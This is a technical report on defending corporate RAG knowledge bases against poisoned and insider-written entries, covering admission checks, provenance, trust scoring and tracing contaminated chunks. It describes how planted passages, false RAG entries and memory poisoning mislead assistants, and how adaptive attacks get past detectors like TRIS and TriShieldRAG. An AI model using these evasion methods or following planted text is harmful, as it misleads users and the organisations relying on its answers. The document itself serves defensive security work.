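T is trust in the author, from 0 to 1, and s is how dangerous the text seems. Of the systems that the entry would affect, a is the share that the author has no right to use, weighted by importance. The projected damage to those systems' security is d, and r is the share of all the company's systems that the entry would affect. MemSentry quarantines an entry if R reaches 0.70. It also quarantines everything from unverified outsiders, which explains its perfect record against their attacks.

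A verified employee has T = 1, which makes the first term zero. The formula for projected damage also includes (1 − T) as a factor, so d is zero too. Even if every other term is at its maximum, the score is:

R = 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60

This is below 0.70, so no entry from a verified employee can reach the threshold, however dangerous it looks. An employee with rights to every affected system also has a = 0, which lowers the maximum to 0.40. An entry from somebody who logs in with that employee's stolen password gets the same score.

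Roy and Basu confirmed this with 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4. They varied the share of 20 systems that one insider was authorised to use from 0% to 100%, and MemSentry quarantined no entries at any level. They say this is deliberate, because a person reviews suspicious entries instead. Human review is reasonable for colleagues, whose unusual requests are often legitimate, but it only works if the software detects the suspicious entries.

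When an insider had full authorisation, the best of four text classifiers sent 91% of the entries that needed review to a person. The others sent 67%, 13% and 3%, and MemSentry accepted the rest. When the insider had no authorisation, every harmless entry was sent for review too.

The classifiers did even worse on ten pairs of nearly identical requests, and none got more than three pairs right. In one pair, an engineer asked the agent to remember a new importance rating for a server, but only one version included the owner's approval. Software can check a record of approvals, which is safer than inferring approval from the wording.

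### Controls on who can write and publish

**Separating the right to write from the right to publish** would stop most accidental entries. Staff can save drafts wherever they like, but the connector indexes only a published folder, and only the owner of each subject can move files into it. The salesperson's hotel note would then not reach the assistant. For customer tickets, the company should likewise index the support team's approved replies but not the customers' messages.

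**Approval by a second person** is worth requiring for subjects where an error could do serious harm, such as bank details, spending limits, access rights and safety rules. An intruder with one stolen account then has to take over an approver's account too, or deceive the approver. The approver should not be the author of the change and should see the extracted text beside the previous version. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that a change to source code normally needs another person's review and leaves a record, whereas a change to their graph needed neither.

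Automatic scanning can't replace this step. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Mohanty, Patel and colleagues got all 500 of their test documents past their own scanner by changing only the formatting.

**The store should record a person's name for each change.** A connector that copies files under its own account may list itself as the source of every file, so it should also store who last edited each one. Agents' search tools should have read-only accounts. If an agent has to write, it should use its own account and a separate index, and record who asked for the text and which documents it used. A person can then approve the text, and anyone who later removes one of those documents can find the text based on it.

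**Contractors' access should expire** when the contract does, unless a named employee renews it. For dismissals, the Opexus case suggests closing every account, revoking access keys and ending remote sessions before the meeting begins. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, also recommends removing inactive accounts, requiring a second login factor and including security terms in suppliers' contracts.

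**Limits on bulk changes** contain the damage from a single account. For example, the store might let one account change 20 published entries an hour and require a second person to approve any more. The limit has to cover administrators too, and no administrator should be able to switch it off alone. It won't catch a single edit, such as a changed hotel cap.

**Logs of changes**, like the deletion log used in restores, should be kept where the store's administrators cannot reach them. Muneeb Akhter destroyed logs as well as databases, and the saleswoman in ConfusedPilot could remove the evidence by deleting her own file. The log should therefore include a copy of every version the connector indexed, with the time and account. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest alerts for records created outside the normal loading process, changes to security-related fields without a matching repair, and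 changes at unusual times.

### When approval is worth the delay

While a correction waits for approval, the assistant keeps giving the old answer. If finance lowers the hotel cap from €170 to €150 and the approver is away for two days, employees will overspend. A delayed safety notice could do more harm than most false entries.

The time spent on review depends mainly on how many documents need approval. Suppose staff change 400 indexed documents a day and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours a day, the full-time work of about four people. If only 12 of them, those on high-impact subjects, need approval, review takes one hour. Reviewers are also more likely to read a short list carefully, since a reviewer with hundreds of routine files will probably start approving them unread.

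New text on a high-impact subject should wait for approval, but the subject's owner should be able to hide an entry at once and have a second person confirm the decision later. Until then, the assistant can show a notice that the rule is under review, with a link to the finance department. Hiding an entry should be reversible and should alert the other approvers, because an insider could hide the correct policy.

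Low-impact material, such as notes on which meeting room has a working projector, can enter the document store without approval if it has a trust label and the retrieval software excludes it from results for questions about money or safety.

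## Checks before a document is admitted

One admission procedure can cover the finance department's travel policy, a scraped page of cancellation terms and a paper on jet lag, because all three become chunks in the same store. Each route still needs its own checks, such as the domain lookup for web pages, and the results of those checks feed into the common procedure.

Researchers have paid little attention to checks at this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies that appeared up to April 2026. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 covered attacks that begin by putting content into the knowledge base. Only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences covered defences that act at that point. The rest covered defences that work during or after retrieval, or that protect confidential data. I therefore inferred the steps below from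 official guidance and separate experiments, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

### Eight steps from arrival to publication

Suppose finance raises the hotel cap from €170 to €180 from 1 January 2027 and puts the new policy in its published folder.

1. Identify the source. The connector looks up the folder in a list of approved sources, each with a named owner. A file from anywhere else waits until somebody vouches for it.
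2. Write the provenance record. The software computes a hash of the file as it arrived, before any other program can change it, and records where it came from and which account saved it.
3. Extract the plain text. An isolated machine converts the file, and a program compares the result with the visible page.
4. Scan the text. The scanner looks for invisible characters, commands addressed to a model, and amounts or bank details that differ from those in other documents.
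5. Assign a trust label. The label depends on the source and on the owner's approval, never on what the document claims about itself.
6. Hold the chunks in a quarantine index. The software computes the vectors from the text and stores them where the assistant can't retrieve them.
7. Run fixed test questions with and without the new chunks, and send any changed answers to the owner.
8. Publish. The software copies the chunks to the live index with the number of their provenance record, and logs who approved them.

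The log should also keep documents that failed a step, since someone probing the scanner will probably fail a few times before succeeding.

Only documents on high-impact subjects need a person's approval, and that approval should stay attached to the entry. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes that, in fields such as law, a committee of experts endorse each document at registration so that the system doesn't have to score it again for every question. For hotel caps, one approver in finance is enough.

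### A filled provenance record

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Document and version | Travel policy, 2027 edition |
| Source | Finance's published folder |
| Last editor | A. Novak, finance, from the login record |
| Collected | 1 December 2026, 22:04 |
| Hash of the original file | 7c1e…a9 |
| Hash of the extracted text | 40bd…f2 |
| Processing | Extractor, chunking rule and embedding model, each with its version |
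| Chunks | Entries 88120 to 88133 |
| Parent documents | None |
| Applies to | Staff of the parent company, but not of the firm it acquired |
| Valid | From 1 January 2027, next review 1 December 2027 |
| Replaces | Travel policy, 2026 edition |
| Trust label | Official, may answer questions about spending limits |
| Approved by | B. Laurent, travel policy owner, 2 December 2026 |
| Test result | 9 of 400 questions retrieved new chunks, 2 answers changed, both as expected |

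The pipeline should fill in as many fields as it can from its own records, and store the author and date from a PDF's properties only as unverified claims. If the file's hash is unchanged but the extracted text's hash differs, the extractor has changed, perhaps after an update.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preserving provenance through every later stage, including summaries and finished answers. It also recommends letting auditors see why a system stores an item, when it expires, which tasks may use it and how to delete it. The "parent documents" field is empty for an original policy but must be filled in for an AI-written summary of that policy.

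The "replaces" field needs the most protection. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, planted three fabricated amendment notices among official UK building guidance. All 18 answers about the affected rules repeated the false value and the claim that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. One answer gave the real width of an escape stair, 800 mm, then wrongly said the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. To prevent this, only the owner of the old document should be able to fill in the field. Writing "this notice replaces the travel policy" in a document would then not change which policy the retrieval software treats as current.

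### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA guidance, which agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand jointly published, covers much of this procedure. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to log the path data takes through an AI system. The log should be a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, so software can add entries but can't change or delete them. This makes it hard for one person to alter data without leaving a trace.

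The guidance also recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, and discarding any downloaded item that fails its hash check. The original version of a dataset should be signed, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. At intake, the organisation should verify as far as possible that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, keep suspicious data out of storage, and sign what it accepts. Each lasting change then becomes a new entry with a note of what changed.

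Most of this guidance is worded for training data, although it does call for the same security standards whenever new data or user feedback reaches a model. Its advice to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check can be adapted for a knowledge base by not answering from the affected collection until somebody has audited it. Its suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones doesn't apply to retrieval, because a planted passage competes only with the few others that score well for the same question.

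The guidance acknowledges that older material may have to be deleted. An organisation can delete bad entries from the store and still keep an append-only ledger if it keeps the ledger outside the store, like the deletion log used in restores. Deleting a chunk then only adds a line to the ledger.

### Test questions before and after

New chunks should be tested alongside the live store. If the test program searched only the quarantine index, the model would receive the new hotel clause however low its similarity score, because there would be no competing chunks. The program should search both indexes with the same embedding model, sort all the results by similarity and pass the top five to the assistant's model. These are the chunks the model would receive when an employee asked the same question after publication.

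Most of the work is cheap. If none of the new chunks reaches the top five for a question, the prompt is the same as before and the model doesn't have to answer again. In the example, the new policy reached the top five for 9 of 400 questions. Suppose a later version of the file, saved from a stolen account, also changes a line in the appendix. The results might look like this:

| Question | Before | After | Owner's expected answer | Result |
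|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can I spend on a hotel in January? | €170 | €180 | €180 | Pass |
| What is the daily meal allowance? | €45 | €45 | €45 | Pass |
| Which account receives the travel agency's payments? | Account on file | A different account | Account on file | Hold |

The owner should write the expected answers in advance. If each run were compared only with the previous one, an attacker could shift the answers in small steps, as with scraped pages.

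Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so each question needs several runs. Mohanty and colleagues measured attack success on ten questions and got 50%, 50% and 60% in one set of three runs, then 40%, 40% and 70% in another with identical inputs. With 100 questions, the results varied by at most 2.3 points. They ran every question three times and used the majority result.

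The owner's list of expected changes is a better guide to the cause of a change in a knowledge base than the change's size or abruptness. The NSA guidance suggests that, in AI systems generally, slow changes in inputs or outputs probably come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack. In a knowledge base, however, a legitimate new policy can also change an answer overnight.

Testing with fixed questions protects only the subjects they cover. When Zou and colleagues planted texts for particular questions, no answer to any other question changed. The program should therefore also have a model write the questions that each new chunk appears to answer, and test those. A planted passage has to match its target question closely, so these tests would probably expose many such passages, although nobody seems to have measured this. They would miss the trigger attacks described in Xu and colleagues'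 survey, in which the planted text ranks highly only if a question contains a signal the attacker chose.

### Filtering and weighting by trust label

A label has no effect until the retrieval software uses it. The simplest use is as a filter. For example, when a question is about spending limits, the software ignores every chunk not labelled official.

He tested such a filter using a manifest, which lists approved documents and their hashes. The retrieval software blocked chunks from any document not on the list. Attack success fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, while accuracy on unattacked questions was 89.7% before and 92.3% after. In another of the system's search modes, however, the filter lowered accuracy by 32 points.

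LightRAG, the system in the test, also has a model write short descriptions of the things and relations mentioned in the documents. The remaining 2.3% came through these descriptions, which the filter couldn't block because they don't record which document they came from. A genuine amendment that He left off the list got through in the same way. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when it was on the list and 3 when it was absent from the store. Because the software may already have copied claims from the chunks into summaries by the time a filter acts on them, He recommends controlling admission before indexing.

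Weighting is gentler than filtering, since it lowers the rank of doubtful chunks without excluding them. In the system that Mohanty and colleagues built, TriShieldRAG, each retrieved passage gets a score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Source is 1 for approved sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for those marked as bad. Consistency measures how many words a passage shares with the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's own score. The software drops any passage that scores below 0.35. The table applies the formula to the hotel question, with invented scores and a consistency of 0.6 throughout.

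| Passage | Source | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official policy, €170 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| False cap of €400, source marked as bad | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| False cap of €400, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| False cap of €400, saved from a finance account | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

None of the false passages scores below 0.35, and the one from a finance account ranks above the policy. Any passage from an approved source scores at least 0.45, so the formula never drops it. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee for honest documents, but it also protects a false document that gets the same label. For a subject with a single official source, filtering passages by source is safer than weighting them.

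Some lists of trust signals mix trust with relevance. RAND's *Data Provenance*, for example, includes topical match alongside institutional affiliation. Attackers write planted passages to match the topic, so a topical match shouldn't raise a passage's trust label.

### Requiring agreement between sources

A third rule accepts a claim only if independent sources support it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, built this into a RAG system that divides the work among several AI agents. One of them, the auditor, gives each claim a risk score:

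R = I × (1 − S)

The system calculates a score, R, for each claim from two values, I and S. I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with it. The system rejects claims with R above 0.65. Suppose a planted passage gives the hotel cap as €400, with I = 0.9. If no other document agrees, R is 0.9 and the system rejects the claim. If the attacker plants enough supporting documents to supply half of the other claims about the cap, R falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

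A document giving the new cap of €180 would fail on its first day, because every older document gives €170 and R is again 0.9. The rule suits facts that many parties can observe, such as whether a hotel has a car park, but not a decision that one department makes. Even for suitable facts, the software should use the provenance records to count separate owners rather than separate documents.

When Yu and colleagues attacked their own system with planted documents that supported one another, 70% of the false claims got past the auditor and 63% of the attacks got through the whole pipeline. They conclude that this kind of check needs outside evidence, such as provenance or the authority of the source.

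### Keeping low-trust text away from actions

The last use of a label is to limit which actions a chunk can trigger. A forum comment may be good evidence about a hotel's breakfast, but it should never trigger an email or an expense claim.

Asking the model to be careful is a weak safeguard. Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions in the retrieved text and ignore suspicious passages. The model noted contradictions in its written reasoning but still endorsed the false claim for 24% of questions, down from 34% without the instruction.

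An alternative is to keep the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. An extractor turns the text into short claims with named fields, such as the thing described, the relation and the source. An auditor rejects risky claims, a gate checks whether enough evidence remains, and a final model writes the answer from the claims that passed. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 27.5% to 2.1%.

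When there was no attack, the system declined to answer 40% of questions. It was right on 78–86% of the questions it did answer, compared with 46–67% for an ordinary RAG system. Counting the questions it declined, it answered about 49% correctly, and the ordinary system about 53%. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. The success rates are less stable than the average suggests. On the SciFact dataset, the rate was 2% with one random sample of questions and 26.5% with another.

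These experiments measured only answers, but the same separation would work for tools, where it's easier to apply. The software can check the labels of all the chunks in the prompt before it lets the model use a tool. If any chunk is unverified, the assistant can still answer, but a person has to confirm any email or payment. When a tool needs a value from low-trust text, a program can pass on only a number or a date in a fixed format. This is stricter than Cordon-MAS, whose claims still contain a sentence of free text that could in principle carry an instruction.

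### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Many researchers have tried to build a scanner that recognises poisoned text by itself, which would make much of this unnecessary. Some early attempts measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, because researchers assumed that planted text reads oddly. In Zou and colleagues' tests, as Mohanty and colleagues report them, this method did worse than guessing. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, while guessing gives 0.5. The planted texts looked less suspicious because a language model had written them fluently.

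Two 2026 systems combine several checks, and their designers tested them against attackers who adapted. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) filters the retrieved text in three ways. One filter groups the passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group, and another removes passages that open with the question's own words. The third, which is slow and optional, has a language model compare each passage with what it learned in training. TriShieldRAG scans each document for suspicious features, re-ranks the remaining documents by trust and has three models from different companies vote on the answer.

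The adapted attacks were simple. Against TRIS, the attacker reworded the question at the start of each planted text. Against TriShieldRAG, the attacker left the question out and gave the document an ordinary title. The table shows attack success with the slow filter in TRIS switched off.

| System and dataset | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Adapted attack, no defence | Adapted attack, defended |
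|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 45% | 32% |
| TRIS, HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 77% | 44% |
| TRIS, MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | – | – |
| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| TriShieldRAG, HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

The first two columns of the TRIS rows aren't strictly comparable with the last two, because Munir and colleagues ran the adapted attack in a slightly different set-up. In that set-up, the original attack succeeded on 55% and 70% of questions when there was no defence.

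TRIS still gave some protection against the adapted attack. On Natural Questions, its slow filter cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%, but took 16–19 seconds per question. The share of correct answers rose from 43% to 61%, compared with 76% for the same system with no attack or defence. Under the original attack, accuracy with TRIS was within 2 percentage points of the no-attack, no-defence level on Natural Questions and within 6 on MS-MARCO, but 16 points below it on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several documents.

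Two things limit how much TRIS could help the travel assistant. First, its main tests retrieved 50 passages per question. With only five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time because there were too few passages to group effectively. Second, the slow filter relies on the model's own knowledge. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten events after the model's training, it abstained every time, and it would presumably do the same for a private hotel cap. They did not test attackers who know which second embedding model TRIS uses, and none of their samples had more than 100 questions.

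TriShieldRAG failed more completely. Mohanty and colleagues found that the scanner had caught the original attack only because each planted document repeated the target question word for word. This gave each document a score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking. Without the question, no document scored above 0.31, and all 500 passed.

The two remaining layers then shared what the paper's title calls one blind spot, because both relied on the same retrieved text. Planted passages make the same false claim in similar words, so they scored highly for consistency and the correct passage looked like the outlier. When the three models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted passages, often including the correct one, and searched again. Planted text began to look more consistent than clean text once it made up 21% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and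 56% on MS-MARCO.

A vote among different companies' models did not help either. When all five passages were planted, the agreement score was 0.96 out of 1 and the answers were wrong 99% of the time. When none were planted, the system still discarded a correct passage for 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded the same fact differently. The vote failed even though the planted documents carried a label marking them as bad, a concession that Mohanty and colleagues call unrealistic.

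### Ten bad entries in a million

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad entries are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of bad entries and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a store of 1,000,000 entries, 10 of them bad, it would flag about 10,000 good entries and 9 or 10 bad ones.

- bad entries flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- good entries flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / 10,009.5 ≈ 0.1%

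A reviewer would have to read about 1,050 flagged entries to find one bad one. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged entries would take 834 hours, or more than 100 working days. For half of the flagged entries to be bad, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one good entry in 105,000.

Scanning only new documents spreads out the review work but doesn't make an alarm more likely to be real. With 400 documents a day, the scanner raises about four false alarms daily, which one person can check in 20 minutes. But at the same rate of bad entries, a bad document arrives about every 250 days, after roughly 1,000 false alarms, and by then the reviewer will probably have stopped reading carefully.

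If a second scanner's mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to flag an entry would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and leave about 9 real hits. TriShieldRAG's later layers failed together, so scanners may not be independent in practice. If an attacker learns to evade a single scanner, the real hits disappear and the 10,000 false alarms remain.

Scanning a smaller set in which bad entries are more common works better. If 5 of the 10 bad entries are among 2,000 chunks about payments and spending limits, scanning only those chunks gives about 20 false alarms and 4.75 hits. Roughly one alarm in five is real, and reviewing all the alarms takes two hours.

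### Origin and truth

| Check | What it tests | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Origin: the file is the one that somebody recorded | A file that was already wrong |
| Signature | Origin: the holder of a particular key signed it | An insider's change, or one made with a stolen key |
| Approved source and provenance record | Origin: where it came from and through which account | A trusted source's mistake |
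| Comparison of extracted and visible text | Content: the model gets what a reader sees | A false statement in plain view |
| Scanner | Content: the text resembles known attacks | A reworded attack, or an ordinary false sentence |
| Comparison with other sources | Content: the claim contradicts something else | A figure that appears only once |
| Test questions | Content: which answers the document changes | Any question that isn't in the set |
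| Owner's approval | Content: a responsible person thinks it is right | An error that the owner shares |

Checks on origin can give definite results, such as whether a hash matches, and an attacker can't get past them by rewording a paragraph. Checks on content are all fallible, and the automatic ones fail most easily against someone who knows how they work.

Knowing where a document came from doesn't show that it is true, because the person who signs it can be mistaken or dishonest. If someone in finance types €810 instead of €180, the file still gets a correct hash, a valid signature and a complete provenance record. Patil states as a formal result that, against an insider with a valid signing key, a defence that checks only provenance lets through exactly as many attacks as no defence at all. The NSA guidance similarly cautions that content credentials (signed metadata on who made and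 edited a file) don't by themselves show whether the content is "true".

A text of unknown origin isn't necessarily false, either. He's filter treated a genuine amendment to the building guidance the same way as the planted documents, because neither was on the list. A company that blocks unlisted sources therefore needs a quick way to add legitimate ones, or its assistant will keep giving the old rule.

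## Tracing and removing contaminated entries

When a contaminated entry gets past the admission checks, the first sign is usually a wrong answer. Suppose an employee complains on 7 December that the assistant approved a hotel at €400 a night, although the cap is €170. Finance has to find the text that led to that answer, any copies of it, and anything else that came from the same source.

### From the answer back to the account

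The quickest way to trace a contaminated entry is through the retrieval log, which records what the software gave the model for each question. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) builds a tracing method on such a log. The log keeps the ranked list of retrieved chunks with their identifiers, the chunks that went into the prompt, the complete prompt, and the answer. A company should also record the time, the user and the version of each model. The complete prompt matters because somebody may later edit or delete a chunk, and its identifier would then no longer lead to the text the model received.

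In this case, the log shows that entry 90417, which gives the cap as €400, was one of the five chunks in the prompt. Its provenance record leads to "Project travel guide", a file of 12 chunks that a contractor's account saved in an indexed folder on 12 November. The investigator then searches the provenance records for everything else that came the same way. Suppose the account saved 31 other files. They may all be accurate, but the assistant shouldn't use them until somebody has read them. If the contractor's password turns out to have been stolen, the search has to cover every file the account could edit.

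The log also shows who else received the figure. If 23 answers used one of the 12 chunks, finance can warn the people who asked, some of whom may already have booked. If the company deletes log entries after 30 days, it will be unable to trace the earliest of these answers when an error takes longer than that to surface. Logs contain employees' questions and passages from confidential files, so few people should be able to read them.

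### What is lost without a log

Without a log, the investigator can ask the assistant the same question again, but the store may have changed since the first answer. The contractor may have corrected the file, or a newer document may have pushed it out of the top five. The investigator can still search the store for chunks that mention hotels and €400. But nobody can show which text produced the original answer, rule out a mistake by the model, or list the other people who received the same figure.

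Asking the model where it got a wrong answer is an unreliable way to find planted texts. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model explain which retrieved texts it had used for a wrong answer. Against two versions of the PoisonedRAG attack, the explanations missed 17–33% of the planted texts.

### Tools that look for the responsible texts

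The same study introduced RAGForensics, which needs only the question, the wrong answer and access to the store. It retrieves the top k chunks and asks a language model whether each one encourages the wrong answer. It sets aside those that do and retrieves again until it has found k chunks that don't. The repetition matters because planted texts can rank just below the cut-off. In the earlier example with five false hotel passages, the fifth ranked sixth, so deleting only the four in the prompt would have moved it into the next prompt.

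In tests of three attacks on three question-answering datasets, RAGForensics classified 97–100% of texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. But it prompts the model to ignore whether a text is true. It will therefore flag the acquired company's valid policy if an employee complains about an answer of €210, and the real policy if somebody falsely reports €170 as wrong.

RAGOrigin, from much the same team, copes with more kinds of attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, first decide how far down the ranking to look. The tool takes the chunks in groups of k, has the model answer from each group alone, and stops when half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. With the five false hotel passages, the first group of five would probably give €400. If the second gave €170, the search would stop at ten chunks, which include all five false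 ones. Each chunk u then gets a score:

score(u) = (S + Q + A) / 3

S is the chunk's similarity to the question, Q is how well a language model can predict the question after reading the chunk, and A is how likely the model is to give the wrong answer after reading it. The tool first puts the three on a common scale. A clustering program then divides the chunks into two groups by score, and the tool flags the higher-scoring group.

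The table compares the two tools on the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets.

| Aim of the attack | Planted texts missed, RAGForensics | Planted texts missed, RAGOrigin | Good texts flagged, RAGForensics | Good texts flagged, RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen wrong answer (five attacks) | 0–1% | 0% | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| A refusal to answer (four attacks) | 54–87% | 0% | 0–4% | 0–3% |

RAGForensics failed on refusals because instructions inside the planted texts misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent per complaint on a machine with eight graphics processors.

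But its clustering step always produces two groups, so it will flag some text even if every chunk is sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check recognised 97% of such errors on public questions, but it is of little use for a private hotel cap, which the model could only guess. They also warn that an attacker could file false complaints to get good documents removed, and recommend that a person check the result before anyone deletes anything. Both studies tested only planted texts, so the accuracy of their methods on a genuine but outdated policy is unknown.

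RAGCharacter, a 2026 tool by Cui and Liu, finds the words within a chunk that caused a wrong answer. It reruns the logged prompt with one chunk blanked out at a time, then one sentence, then shorter phrases, and keeps the smallest piece whose removal eliminates that answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the planted words, it averaged 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. These scores cover only answers that repeated a planted claim. TRACE, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), doesn't need a complaint because it looks for the attacker's answer within the documents. It detected planted texts better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

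### When several texts are responsible

Sometimes no single chunk contains the error. One page might correctly state that project staff follow the client's travel rules, and another might correctly give the client's cap as €400. If the system retrieves both, an employee on a different project may get the wrong cap. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can combine passages that each look harmless to lead a model to a false conclusion and get past filters that examine each document separately.

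Blanking out chunks one at a time gives confusing results when several chunks contribute to a wrong answer. If the answer needs two pages together, removing either one corrects it, so a tool may name one page and miss the other. If two copies of a false guide each support the answer, removing one changes nothing, so the tool may miss both. RAGCharacter handles copies by keeping the first piece blanked out and searching again, but by default it stops after three rounds. Cui and Liu list responsibility shared among several chunks as an open problem.

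RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the planted texts in an attack that worked only when two of them appeared together. But each text began with the target question, so its similarity score alone would have made it stand out. Texts that don't resemble the question would probably be harder to find.

### A false document inside a real one

Suppose the contractor's guide contains a false RAG entry, a passage made to look like a separate search result, titled "Finance update, November 2026". The assistant may cite that title, but the store has no entry with that title to delete.

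The trick is detectable because the answer cites a document that isn't among the five entries in the log. The administrator then has to delete the chunk that contains the passage. If the surrounding document is genuine and has to stay, its owner should remove the passage from the source file, and the pipeline should process the file again.

According to MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, attackers may imitate a system's entries using keywords they have discovered in it. A company can search all its chunks for the markers its own software places between documents, since ordinary files rarely contain them. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, does not yet link this attack to any defence.

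### Where deleted text survives

Deleting the 12 entries removes the guide from searches, but the same claim may exist in several other places.

| Where the claim survives | Why deleting the entries misses it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy under another name | It has its own entries | Compare hashes of the extracted text, then search with the bad chunks as queries |
| Leftover chunks of a replaced document | The new version has fewer chunks | List entries that belong to an old version |
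| Entries marked as deleted | The database hides them first and erases them later | Check the clean-up settings |
| Replicas (live copies on other machines) | A machine may have been offline during the deletion | Look up the identifiers on each machine |
| Cached answers | The software replies without searching the store | Empty the cache |
| Summaries | They are new texts with a different author | Search the "parent documents" field |
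| Knowledge graphs | A model has turned the claim into a record | Search for the source recorded with each item |
| Agent memory | An agent saved the claim during a conversation | Find the conversations that used the bad entries |

Updating a document can accidentally leave old chunks in the store. Suppose the pipeline numbers chunks by position, and the contractor replaces the 12-chunk guide with a corrected 9-chunk version. The new text overwrites chunks 1 to 9, but chunks 10 to 12 keep the old text. To prevent this, the pipeline should delete every entry for the old version whenever it publishes a new one.

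Many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted at first, because removing it from a graph index means repairing the links that run through it. Searches skip the marked entries, so answers improve straight away, but the text stays on disk until a clean-up job rewrites that part of the store. If the job starts only when a fifth of a 50,000-entry section is marked, deleting 40 entries won't trigger it. Until the job runs, any copy of the disk can include the deleted text. Products differ in when they clean up and how they handle a replica that missed a deletion, so an administrator should check the manual before an incident.

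Derived texts are the hardest to find because they may share no wording with the original. If a knowledge graph doesn't record its sources, as in He's LightRAG tests, the company can't remove just one document's claims and has to rebuild that part of the graph. Agent memory can also carry a claim into later work. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA) in which planted memories affect an agent's later queries or actions, even in other sessions.

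### Removing the contractor's guide

Suppose an employee in human resources saved the guide again as "Travel rules for new starters", which added 12 more chunks. A project manager pasted its text into a wiki page, which became 14 chunks because of the added headings. An AI agent used it for a monthly travel briefing, which became 2 chunks. With the original 12 chunks, the store holds 40 bad entries. The published experiments end with the removal of the texts their tools identified, so the order below is an inference from how the parts of a RAG system work.

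1. Save the log, the file and its chunks as evidence, and pause the automatic deletion of logs and snapshots.
2. Suspend the contractor's account and pause the connector for the folder.
3. Hide the 12 known entries from searches, and have the assistant show a notice on questions about hotel caps.
4. Find the other 28. The hash of the extracted text identifies the renamed copy, a search with the bad chunks finds the wiki page, and the "parent documents" field leads to the briefing. Hide these too.
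5. Remove the guide, its copy and the briefing at the source, and have the wiki page's owner delete the pasted text.
6. Delete the 40 entries from every replica and add them to the deletion log.
7. Empty the answer cache, delete any agent memories based on the entries, and have the agent write the briefing again.
8. Record that every snapshot since 12 November contains the guide.
9. Test the store, then restart the connector.

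The administrator hides the contaminated entries before searching for copies because any question asked during the search could produce another wrong answer or summary. The source files have to be deleted before the entries, or a connector may index the files again. If the administrator emptied the cache first, it could refill with the €400 answer.

A correct answer to the original question is not enough to show that the removal worked. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a single planted text among five changed the answer only about half the time, so the assistant might reply "€170" with a false chunk still in its prompt. The test should examine what the system retrieves:

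- Looking up the 40 identifiers on each replica should return nothing.
- A search with each of the 12 original chunks should return no other text that gives the cap as €400. The search should cover the nearest 50 results, since a leftover might rank sixth.
- The original question, in several wordings and with the cache switched off, should retrieve the official policy and none of the bad text.
- The same checks should pass again after the connector's next run.

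Deleting only the false sentence from the guide is riskier than removing the whole guide. Cui and Liu tested their method on the logged prompt and caution that the result may not hold after the system retrieves again or divides the text differently. An edited chunk also needs a new vector, which can change its rank. Removing the whole guide is simpler, and finance can readmit the useful parts later.

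### Removing entries or rebuilding the store

The alternative is to build a new index from verified sources. Suppose the store holds 10,000 documents in 200,000 chunks of 600 tokens, and checking a document takes five minutes.

| | Remove traced entries | Rebuild one collection | Rebuild the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to check | The contractor's 31 other files | 500 | 10,000 |
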